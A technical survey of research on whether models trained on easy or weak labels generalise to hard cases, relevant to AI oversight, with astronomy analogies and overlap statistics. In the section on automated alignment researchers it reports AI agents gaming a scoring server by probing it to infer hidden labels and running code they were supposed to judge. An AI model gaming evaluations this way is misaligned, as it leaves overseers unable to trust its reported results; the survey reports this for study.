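The view took shape in experiments from 2023 and 2024. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave language models easy questions with correct answers and tested them on hard ones. They compared the result with two others: the same model given hard questions with correct answers, and the same model given no examples at all. Their measure is

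supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) ÷ (hard − none)

where each term is the accuracy on hard questions after that kind of training. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, easy examples have recovered 8/10 = 80% of the gap.

Since there is no agreed measure of how hard a question is, the team used seven. Six reflect difficulty for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how badly smaller language models predict the answer. These measures correlate only weakly with each other, but under nearly every measure, models did worse on harder questions.

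The team also used three training methods. In-context learning puts eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal representations, and QLoRA fine-tunes a small set of added parameters. The main results are for in-context learning with Llama-2-70b, an openly available model.

| Questions | Easy | Hard | Gap recovered | 95% margin |
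|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science | grades 3–5 | grade 8 | 96% | ±10 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | high school | college | 97% | ±59 |
| StrategyQA, general knowledge | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% | ±93 |
| GSM8k, arithmetic word problems | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% | ±60 |

The paper's headline figure is 70 to 100%, but the margins of error are very wide outside ARC. One reason is that the figure is a ratio, and dividing by a small gap makes it unstable. On MMLU questions of both levels together, for example, ten examples raised accuracy only from 48% to 57%. The firmest evidence therefore comes from ARC, where the hard questions are school science for 13-year-olds.

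Even so, this is very different from the supernova case, where extra labels of the usual bright kind barely improved the classifier. That classifier had no information about faint supernovae, whereas a language model was probably trained on a good deal of college science.

Hase and colleagues go further and argue that easy labels can be better than hard ones. Hard questions take longer to label, and people make more mistakes on them. Experts get at least 28% of one set of graduate-level science questions wrong. The team assumed that hard questions have twice the error rate of easy ones, and trained linear probes on MMLU with deliberately corrupted labels. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on the easy labels gave better results on hard questions. Easy labels also gave better results more often than not when hard ones cost twice as much, so that the same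 budget bought half as many.

The benefit shrinks as the difference in difficulty between the easy and hard questions grows. For college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* later found a similar weakening more generally. The team that ran the college-question tests also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions during pretraining and may have remembered hard answers instead of working them out.

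### A grader trained on easy mathematics

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) separated the model that writes solutions from the model that grades them. It used MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. The models had solutions for levels 1 to 3, which counted as easy, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

Simply fine-tuning a generator on the easy solutions worked somewhat less well than fine-tuning it on solutions from all five levels. With the better of two sets of solutions, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 32.2% of 500 test problems from all levels after training on the easy solutions, compared with 35.4% after training on the full range. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30.0% and 31.4%.

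The team expected a grader to generalise better, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. A hard problem may need a clever idea and fifteen steps, but many of those steps are ordinary algebra that also appears in easy problems. A process reward model grades each step separately, so what it learns from short, easy solutions can apply to long ones.

The grader can then help choose among the generator's answers to a problem. The generator writes many solutions, and the grader scores each one by multiplying its estimated probabilities that the individual steps are correct. Each final answer's total is the sum of the scores of the solutions that reach it, and the answer with the highest total wins this weighted vote. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two give 15, with scores of 0.8 and 0.9. A simple majority vote would choose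 12, but the weighted vote chooses 15 by 1.7 to 0.6.

The 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% in this way with 1,024 attempts per problem. Majority voting over 256 attempts gave between 43% and 46%, depending on the training data. Weighted voting helped most on the harder problems, which is the best evidence in the paper that the grader's skill carried over.

The team also used the grader to train the generator by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring solutions more likely. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, just above the 33.0% of the best earlier model of this kind, which had trained on problems from all levels. But of the 26 additional problems it solved, 23 were easy and three were hard, although the published percentages imply that the test had 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. Another training method reached the same scores using only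 easy questions, and did worse when the team added hard questions for the grader to score.

The gain was clearer in a programming test. Sun and colleagues trained a generator and a grader only on introductory problems. The generator's single most likely program fully solved 6.0% of interview-level problems and 1% of competition problems. When the grader picked the best of 16 programs, those shares rose to 10.7% and 3%.

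### The objection that examples teach only a format

One objection is that the easy examples in these experiments taught the models only how to format an answer. Pretrained models often continue a question with more questions, or put the answer somewhere inside a paragraph. Llama-2-70b solved 5% of GSM8k problems with no examples and 56% with eight, and it seems unlikely that it learned arithmetic from eight examples. The objection matters for oversight because a model that had learned only a format would not have learned which answers are right, and would be no more trustworthy on hard questions than before.

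Hase and colleagues tested this on MMLU and StrategyQA with examples that had the right format but were trivially simple. If the format were all that mattered, these should have worked as well as real questions. Instead, accuracy on hard questions varied with the difficulty of the examples, and in three of four comparisons the best set of examples beat the others by a statistically significant margin. The team concludes that the examples encourage the model to answer correctly. (This control did not include GSM8k, where the format probably mattered most.)

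The results on MATH suggest that whether easy examples are enough depends on the quality of their solutions. One set of solutions came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to act as an assistant. With these, using only easy examples instead of examples from all levels made almost no difference. The other set came from ChatGPT and gave higher accuracy, and with it examples from all levels beat easy ones by up to 3.2 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model may learn only the format from poor solutions but learn principles from good ones. If so, easy data can match hard data simply because neither taught the model much.

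### What else easy labels can point to

Even if a model learns more than a format from easy labels, it may not learn what the developer intended. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to choose the response that better follows an instruction, then tested them on 69 shifts between training and test data. These fell into eight categories, including changes of subject, language, response quality and difficulty.

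Six of the shifts went from easy to hard, in general instructions, science questions, mathematics, programming, ranking puzzles and Raven's matrices (puzzles about picking the shape that completes a pattern). After training on easy Raven puzzles, a model with 30 billion parameters reached 75% on much harder ones. The paper describes this figure in one place as accuracy, for which guessing would yield 50%, and in another as a share of the model's performance after training on the hard puzzles. Transfer between subjects was sometimes even better. A model trained to judge answers to programming questions was right 84% of the time on American history.

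However, the team warns that these results are misleading. The models did much worse in two of the categories, which contained shifts designed to reveal what they had learned. For example, when an instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying it, they often chose the response that disobeyed. Their choices agreed with the correct answer on 66% of test examples, but agreed on 70% with the much simpler rule of picking whichever response was more predictable to the pretrained model. Good responses are usually the more predictable ones, so a reward model can do well on an ordinary test without having learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction.

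Clymer and colleagues could not establish why the models behaved this way. Training may draw on whatever is most prominent in the pretrained model, such as the manner of a helpful person on the internet. Pretraining would then have supplied the right concept along with several close substitutes, and labels for ordinary cases are consistent with all of them.

### Labels that may be wrong anywhere

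Easy-to-hard generalization assumes that the easy labels are right. Researchers have also studied what happens when a capable model learns from a teacher that makes mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model as the teacher, to represent people who may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

1. Train a small model on correct labels, and let it label new examples. Some of these labels will be wrong.
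2. Train a large model on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

Weak-to-strong generalization means that the large model in step 2 does better than its teacher. The usual measure is

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the result of step 3. In one experiment on images, the teacher was AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, which was right on 56.6% of the pictures. A classifier built on a much stronger network reached 64.2% when it learned from AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when it learned from the correct ones. It therefore recovered 7.6/18.3, or 42% of the gap.

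The astronomical equivalent of this setup would be a survey in which a mediocre program had classified every supernova, bright and faint. Easy-to-hard generalization matches the more familiar situation, in which astronomers have correctly classified the bright ones from their spectra and the rest have no label. In the paper's terms, the first mainly involves noisy labels and a changed relationship between input and label, while the second is a classic case of covariate shift. Which better describes AI oversight depends on what people do with a case they cannot judge. If they leave it out, the remaining labels are mostly right but cover easy cases, whereas if they label it anyway, some of the labels will be wrong, probably in systematic ways.

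The results varied widely by task. On 22 sets of language questions, a model from the GPT-4 family typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, it recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers. When predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This low figure is discouraging because the task is the closest of the three to how developers supervise models in practice.

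The team got much better results on the language questions by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher's label. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The research group EleutherAI tried several modifications of the setup, and only a version of this one showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

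It makes sense that confidence helps if the student already knows the answers, since the main danger is then that it copies its teacher's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of them than smaller ones did. But Burns and colleagues caution that future models may be much better at imitating people than these students were at imitating small models. The students had also read a great deal of human text on such questions, which may have made their knowledge unusually easy to bring out. (The image experiment avoids this problem, because the stronger network had learned from pictures without labels.)

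The same paper contains a small test of easy-to-hard generalization using chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. Training on correct solutions to easy puzzles improved accuracy on average, and the gains often extended to puzzles rated 1,500 or more, well above those in training. On puzzles rated above 2,000, however, the models did no better than without this training, and sometimes slightly worse.

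These results also use a different baseline from those of Hase and colleagues, which affects the comparison. Suppose a teacher is right 60% of the time, and the large model would be right 75% of the time with no training and 80% with correct labels. If the large model is still right 75% of the time after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher's accuracy and 80%, or 75% of the performance gap, even though the labels contributed nothing. Hase and colleagues measure from the untrained model, which would put the recovery at zero.

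### Doing without labels

If labels only point to something the model has already learned, it may be possible to find it without them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) describes a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for the set of labels that the model scores as most coherent as a whole.

Its main ingredient is mutual predictability. Take a set of examples with provisional labels, hide one label, show the model all the others and ask how probable the hidden one is. Repeat this for every example and add up the logarithms:

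mutual predictability = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other examples and their labels)

The sum is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model recognises. Suppose the examples are solutions to arithmetic problems. If the correct solutions are labelled "true" and the incorrect ones "false", the model can infer each label from the others and may give each a probability of 0.9. Four such labels score 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern, the model may give each a probability of 0.5, and the score is 4 × ln 0.5 = −2.77.

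Labelling every example "true" would also make the labels very predictable. To prevent this, the method multiplies mutual predictability by a constant and then subtracts the number of logical contradictions in the labels. The constant sets the balance between the two. Labels contradict each other when, for example, two different answers to the same problem are both labelled "true", or when response A is labelled better than B and B is labelled better than A.

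There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all. ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the total score improves, and occasionally if it does not, which helps the search escape a bad start. Finally, the team fine-tunes the model on the labels it produced.

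| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a solution to an arithmetic problem is correct | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Whether an answer repeats a common misconception | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per example) |
| Which of two blog posts has a male author | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

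The last task is the most relevant because people are bad at it. The five people the team recruited were right 60% of the time, so their labels would have been a poor guide. The model could do much better without their labels.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether any labels of similar accuracy would have worked, as one might expect if labels teach only the format. They randomly flipped some of the correct labels until the accuracy matched that of ICM's labels. Models given these labels did substantially worse, so it mattered which labels were wrong. The team suspects that ICM's labels fit better with the model's own understanding of the task.

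The method also worked on a much larger scale. The team used it to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. When scored by another reward model, the assistant did as well on average as one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and coding, where the team suspects the human labels were especially good.

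ICM can only find concepts that are prominent in the model. In a test designed to make it fail, the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. Nothing in the poems could reveal this preference, so even an easy label would have given the model information it lacked. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests such methods under other difficult conditions, including unbalanced classes and impossible tasks.

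### Agents that search for better methods

Anthropic reported in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) that AI agents had made rapid progress on the weak-to-strong problem. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings in a forum. The task was to choose the better of two chat responses, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The agents had no access to the correct labels, but a server reported how much of the performance gap each submitted method recovered, and they tried to increase that share.

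Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. After five more days and about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97. One of their methods, which scored 0.78, shows how a student can learn from a poor teacher. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and combines this with the student's own opinion by Bayes' theorem. Suppose the teacher prefers response A and is right 60% of the time on such examples, while the student gives B a probability of 0.8. The probability of A is then

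(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.27

so the method now favours B. The student trains on the revised probabilities, and the process repeats.

The agents' best method carried over to new tasks, scoring 0.94 for judging solutions in mathematics and 0.47 for code. The code score is still about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved, and the code test included harder problems than the training set. Another of the agents' top methods scored 0.75 in mathematics but made results on code worse.

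The Bayesian method did not work as well on a larger model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The base model had only weak preferences between the responses. In the example above, if the student gave A and B equal probability, the result would be the teacher's 0.60, and the method would correct nothing. The team thinks a better way of eliciting the model's preferences might help, and it tried only the simplest.

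The 0.97 may be inflated, because the agents could submit as many methods as they liked and so tune them to the test. Some also cheated by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score to work out the correct labels, or by running the code they were supposed to judge. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, and the scores on new tasks are better evidence than the 0.97. But the search depended on a score calculated from the correct answers, much as Kyle Boone's formula for unknown objects depended on the public score in PLAsTiCC. Agents could look for a good method on questions with known answers, but developers would then have to trust it on questions without them.

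In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner instead had the agents optimise scores on public tests for problems such as deception and flattery, while largely preserving the model's general abilities. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted.

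## How far learning carries beyond the labelled cases

Weighting and stratifying rely on overlap, the condition that every kind of target case has some chance of getting a trusted label. The hardest tasks people give to AI systems may not meet this condition. That would be a serious problem only if a model trained on easy labels loses skill as cases get harder. Most experiments on easy labels compared only one easy group of questions with one hard group, so they show little about how quickly skill declines.

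### Training on one level of difficulty at a time

Yeganeh Kordi and colleagues, in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, divided six sets of questions into ten levels of difficulty each. They ignored human opinions and judged difficulty by how well AI models had done. A public leaderboard supplied the answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 models, depending on the set. To these the team fitted the Rasch model, a standard tool for school tests:

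P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θⱼ − βᵢ)))

Here θⱼ is the ability of model j and βᵢ is the difficulty of question i. A model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. The fit finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain the recorded answers. Fitting only a random quarter of the models gives almost the same order of questions, so the result hardly depends on which models are included. The team also tried versions with more parameters, for example to allow for guessing, but one of these placed questions that no model could answer in the middle of the difficulty scale.

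The team split each set by difficulty into ten equal bins. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the correct answers in one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. For comparison, they tested the same models without this training.

Training on one bin helped most in neighbouring bins and helped less as the gap in difficulty grew. When the gap was large, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, models trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins but got worse quickly in the harder half. Transfer from hard to easy was no more reliable. On a set of varied reasoning puzzles, training on the hardest bins made models worse at easy ones. Larger models were more accurate overall but showed the same pattern.

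The results also varied between question sets. Training on school science questions changed almost nothing at any level. On arithmetic word problems, training transferred moderately well in the Qwen models but mostly failed to transfer in the Llama models.

Some of the weak transfer may come from how little training data there was. A bin contains 117 school science questions, or about 76 questions from MuSR, a set of long mystery stories. Kordi and colleagues left two other sets out of the main results because models did not seem to learn anything from bins of fewer than 55 questions, and 76 is not much more. Small bins also make the test noisy. With 117 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is almost four percentage points.

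### Why the earlier results looked better

These findings seem to contradict two other results. Hase and colleagues found that easy examples worked nearly as well as hard ones, and Sun and colleagues found that their grader of easy mathematics solutions helped with hard problems. But the experiments differ in several ways.

One difference between the studies by Hase and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues is the baseline they use to measure transfer. Suppose a model gets 60% of hard questions right without training, and 62% after training on either easy or hard questions. Hase and colleagues would report that easy data recovered 100% of the gap. Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of two percentage points, which looks like almost no transfer. Kordi and colleagues' models had also already learned to follow instructions, so they had less to gain from seeing the format of an answer.

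The studies also divide their questions differently. With ten bins, the training and test questions can be much further apart in difficulty than with two or three groups. The mathematics problems in the new study all came from the hardest of the five levels in MATH, so even its "easy" bin consists of problems that Sun and colleagues counted as hard.

The training method may matter as much as either. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Every model got significantly worse when they fine-tuned it on the solutions supplied with MATH, so they had to use correct solutions written by models of the same families instead. Some of the losses elsewhere may therefore come from imitating an unfamiliar kind of answer rather than from the gap in difficulty.

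Experiments with reinforcement learning support this suspicion. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) generated two types of arithmetic word problems whose difficulty they could set exactly. In one type, each step uses the result of the previous step, and in the other, the solver combines many quantities at once. They rewarded models for correct final answers to easier problems and tested them on harder ones.

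| Model | Chained steps: trained on 1–5, tested on 11–18 | Combined quantities: trained on 2–10, tested on 16–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 3% → 27% | 0% → 53% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44% → 87% | 10% → 87% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 20% → 28% | 51% → 59% |

Supervised fine-tuning on the same kinds of problem sometimes made models worse at the hard ones. Mordig and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning teaches the particular structures in the training problems, while rewards encourage a model to search for a solution. Rewards helped only when the model already had some ability at the task.

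*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Training on easy cases improved results on hard ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning. However, when the team kept the procedure but presented it in a different form, transfer was almost zero or even negative. A model can therefore succeed on hard cases in a familiar form but fail on easy cases in an unfamiliar one.

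*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports another large gain. Training a model with rewards on easy tasks in a simulated online shop raised its score on hard ones by 60.1 points. Much of that gain may come from learning how to operate the shop, which both easy and hard tasks require.

Given these results, the pessimistic reading of Kordi and colleagues is too strong as a general claim about language models. But the harder arithmetic problems were designed as longer or larger versions of easy ones, and judging whether a safety argument holds may not be an extension of any task people can check.

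There is more agreement on the value of variety. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model corrects a student's own attempts. Training on grade-school problems and training on extremely hard ones gave final scores within two points of each other, but both generally did worse than training on a mix of difficulties.

### Hard for people and hard for the model

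The choice of difficulty measure affects more than the size of the result, because human and model difficulty differ considerably. One question for eight-year-olds asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It fell in the hardest tenth for models, while an eighth-grade question about the drawbacks of dams fell in the easiest tenth.

Kordi and colleagues measured the relation with rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.56, for the length of the answer to a mathematics problem. For the number of reasoning steps, it was 0.49 on arithmetic word problems but −0.08 on the MATH benchmark. Most of the other values were close to zero.

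These are crude measures of human difficulty, and using only the hardest level of MATH probably lowers its correlations. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used a better measure in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, based on how secondary-school students did on about 4,000 competition problems. They trained a linear probe to predict a model's chance of success from its internal state before it began to answer. The difficulty predicted by the probe was related to difficulty for students, but the correlation fell from about 0.65 when the model reasoned briefly to about 0.45 when it reasoned at length.

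An important difference from astronomy is that a question that is hard for people still reaches the model complete and as legible as an easy one. In astronomy, faintness makes a supernova less likely to get a spectrum and also makes its light curve noisier, so the classifier has the least information about the objects without labels.

The weak correlation between what people and models find hard also helps with overlap. In AI oversight, cases get labels if people can judge them, but how far a model has to generalise beyond those labels depends on what the model itself finds hard. If the two kinds of difficulty are only loosely related, a sample of questions that people find easy will include many that models find hard. In that respect, the human-based splits of Hase and colleagues are closer to real oversight, and the study by Kordi and colleagues shows what happens if the labels cover only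 what models find easy.

All these questions have known answers that people produced or could check, so they cannot show whether tasks beyond any person's judgement are also harder for models. School grade and answer length also don't measure how hard an answer is to evaluate, which determines whether it can have a trusted label.

### Teachers on unfamiliar ground

People may also label cases outside their experience instead of leaving them out, and then it is the teacher who has to generalise. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* by training weak models on one kind of data and having them label another kind for a stronger student.

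A stronger network learned to recognise pictures from AlexNet, a 2012 network, and was then tested on pictures damaged in 19 ways, such as by adding blur, noise or frost. The student was less accurate than its teacher on 11 of the 19 types of damage. In one version of the test, the student recovered 74% of the performance gap on clean pictures, 44% when the colours were too intense, and −9% when the pictures looked as if seen through rough glass.

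The team's remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each one, whereas importance weighting assigns weights to the cases.

1. Train several weak models that differ in their random starting values.
2. Train the student only on cases where all the teachers agree, giving the teachers equal weight.
3. Continue on all the cases, using the weighted average of the teachers' predictions as the label. At each step, adjust both the student and the teachers' weights to reduce the disagreement between the student and the weighted label.

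Suppose the student gives a picture a 70% chance of showing a cat and a 30% chance of showing a dog. A teacher that gives "cat" a probability of 100% adds −ln 0.7 = 0.36 to the loss, and one that gives "dog" 100% adds −ln 0.3 = 1.20. Step 3 therefore shifts weight to the first teacher. In most of the team's runs, the teacher with the highest final weight was also the most accurate, although the student was trained without ground-truth labels.

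The table shows accuracy on three sets of photographs with real shifts. The new pictures came from different camera locations, hospitals or years.

| Task | Weak teacher | Student, one teacher | Student, RAVEN with three teachers | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying wild animals | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Finding tumours in tissue | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
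| Classifying satellite images | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |

Jeon and colleagues describe this as a 55% improvement over the best alternative, but that figure is relative. On average, RAVEN recovered 16% of the performance gap, compared with 10% for a plain average of three teachers and 2% for a single teacher. With five to seven teachers, it recovered 19%. A student with a single teacher recovered about 61% on ordinary pictures without a shift, so RAVEN did not make up most of the loss caused by the shift.

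RAVEN did better on text. When teachers trained to judge which responses were more helpful had to judge which were less harmful, RAVEN recovered 59% of the gap, compared with 22% for a single teacher. The whole gap in this test was only about seven percentage points.

The method works because the teachers' average tends to resemble the best teacher. The student first learns that average, then gives more weight to whichever teacher is closest to it. If most of the teachers made the same mistake, the student would give less weight to the one that was right. The team also acknowledges that teachers differing only in their random starting values are a poor imitation of human experts with different training.

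### Why weights fade in large networks

If skill does fade with distance, giving extra weight to the hardest labelled cases may do very little to help in a large network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weightings that made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. The weighting had a strong effect early in training, but the effect gradually disappeared. After 1,000 passes through the data, networks with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of the test pictures on average, compared with 78% for networks with the same weighting but different random starting values.

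The explanation lies in the usual loss function. Let mᵢ be how far case i lies on the correct side of the boundary between the classes, and let s be the overall scale of the network's scores. A large network can eventually classify every training case correctly, and from then on it can reduce the loss simply by increasing s. The weighted loss from case i is then roughly

wᵢ exp(−s mᵢ) = exp(−s (mᵢ − (ln wᵢ)/s))

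A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as moving the case closer to the boundary by (ln 100)/s, or 4.6/s, which is 0.92 when s is 5 and 0.009 when s is 500. As training continues, the boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest cases on either side, whatever their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) worked out the theory, and a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found that the effect of the weights fades.

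A different loss can prevent it. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, used one that falls as a power of the score instead of exponentially. For a case well inside the correct side, the weighted loss is roughly

wᵢ / (s mᵢ)^α = s^(−α) × wᵢ / mᵢ^α

Increasing s now shrinks every case's loss by the same factor, so the weights keep their relative influence. In the team's tests, this raised accuracy by up to 9% over the usual loss with weights. But the best weights differed from the standard ones. In the team's theoretical example, a class ten times rarer than the other needs a weight of about 1,000.

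Stopping training early also preserves the effect of the weights. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT, the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle, whereas developers usually make three or four. Weights can therefore still influence a language model in ordinary fine-tuning, but how much depends on when training stops. Penalising large parameters also restores some of the effect. Leaving out some of the over-represented cases works without any such adjustment.

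None of this creates information. Because so few of the 1,102 labelled supernovae were faint, their effective sample size for estimating an average over the targets was about 59, and a better loss function would not change that number.

### Overlap in many dimensions

Whether any labelled case resembles a given target depends on how much detail the comparison includes. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, show that more detail makes overlap harder to satisfy. They study medical and social data, where e(x) is the probability of receiving a treatment, but the same mathematics applies when it is the probability of having a label. Their condition is strict overlap:

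η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η

for some fixed η above zero. Without such a margin, some importance weights can be arbitrarily large.

Suppose each case has 100 independent yes-or-no features, and each feature is "yes" for 55% of the targets and 45% of the labelled cases. Any single feature barely distinguishes the two groups. But a typical target has 55 yeses and 45 noes, and that combination is (0.55/0.45)¹⁰ = 7.4 times as probable among the targets as among the labelled cases. If the two sets are the same size, the target's propensity score, meaning the probability that a case with its features is labelled, is 0.12. With 1,000 such features, the ratio becomes (0.55/0.45)¹⁰⁰, or about 500 million, and the score falls to about two in a billion.

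For independent features with a standard deviation of 1 and two sets of equal size, strict overlap implies

average difference between the two sets' means ≤ √(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p

where p is the number of features. With η = 0.1, the limit is 0.27 for 100 features and 0.027 for 10,000. Leaving features out is not a safe way around this, because covariate shift is more plausible when x includes everything that affected both the selection and the label.

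A language model represents a question as thousands of numbers. These numbers are far from independent, which loosens the limit, but difficulty is easy to predict from them. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models, and the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with how hard students found competition problems. Even a simple model based on word frequencies reached 0.72 to 0.74 in the later study by Lugoloobi and colleagues. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), a probe trained on olympiad-style problems placed grade-school arithmetic at the easy end. So a classifier could probably separate the questions people can check from many of those they cannot, and strict overlap would then fail in the full representation.

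Learning can still carry over when the labelled and unlabelled sets don't fully overlap, because they need to overlap only in the features that matter for the label. D'Amour and colleagues describe a weaker condition, in which some summary r(x) contains everything in x that helps to predict the outcome, and the two sets overlap in r(x). The step-by-step grader of Sun and colleagues may have benefited from this, because the individual steps overlap even though a classifier could easily tell long, hard solutions from short, easy ones. StratLearn may likewise have been able to classify faint supernovae that had no labelled counterparts because they shared their simulated templates with the bright ones.

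### A measurement that would settle the point

Researchers could measure overlap in a language model directly. They would collect answers that experts can verify and an equal number that experts cannot, record the model's internal representation of each, and train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap no such classifier can be right more than 1 − η of the time. They also prove that

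share of cases with a score between t and 1 − t ≤ (1 − accuracy of the best possible classifier) / t

If a classifier were right 99% of the time on new cases, at most 0.01/0.1 = 10% of the cases could have a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all the others would be recognisable as one kind or the other, leaving very few comparable cases for weighting to use. Low accuracy would be weaker evidence that the two kinds overlap, since a better classifier might still find a difference.

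That would show whether overlap fails. To learn whether the failure matters, the researchers would also need trusted labels for some hard cases, perhaps from months of expert work on each. They would group these cases by propensity score and measure how accurate a checker trained only on easy labels was in each group. The STACCATO team could do this for supernovae because the simulation supplied every true type, and the team's uncorrected classifier did far worse in the groups with the lowest scores. If a checker's accuracy stayed level down to the lowest scores, that kind of task would not need overlap in the full representation. A hundred hard cases in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 75%.

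A fall could still mean either that the checker does not recognise unfamiliar cases or that correctness depends on different things in hard cases. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual measure of a change in the labelling rule is not well defined where the two sets of inputs do not overlap. That measure compares the probability of a label given the same input in both sets, and for some hard inputs there is no labelled case to compare.

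## Whether easy and hard cases follow the same labelling rule

Weighting and stratifying can fail even when labelled and unlabelled cases overlap completely. Besides overlap, both methods assume covariate shift, which does not hold if the chance of getting a label depends on the label itself, even among cases with the same features. Astronomers have this problem with galaxies and have measured how much error it causes.

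### Galaxies whose spectra fail

An astronomer has to recognise a feature in a galaxy's spectrum to get its redshift. One of the most useful is a pair of oxygen emission lines at about 373 nanometres. They appear at 746 nanometres in a galaxy at redshift 1, and at 895 nanometres at redshift 1.4, close to the end of the range that optical spectrographs cover. Moretti and colleagues point out that galaxies between redshifts 1.4 and 2.5 consistently lack trusted redshifts, because the oxygen lines have left that range and strong ultraviolet lines have not yet entered it.

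Whether a galaxy gets a label depends partly on its redshift, which is the label itself. Suppose 100 galaxies have identical brightness and colours, but 60 are at redshift 1.0 and 40 are at redshift 1.6. Spectra give secure redshifts for 90% of the nearer galaxies and 30% of the more distant ones.

| | At redshift 1.0 | At redshift 1.6 | Mean redshift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All galaxies | 60 | 40 | 1.24 |
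| Spectrum succeeds | 54 | 12 | 1.11 |
| Spectrum fails | 6 | 28 | 1.49 |

The labelled galaxies give a mean of 1.11 instead of 1.24. Weighting cannot correct this, because the 66 labelled galaxies have the same features and so get the same weight. Stratifying cannot either, because all 100 have a propensity score of 0.66 and fall into the same group.

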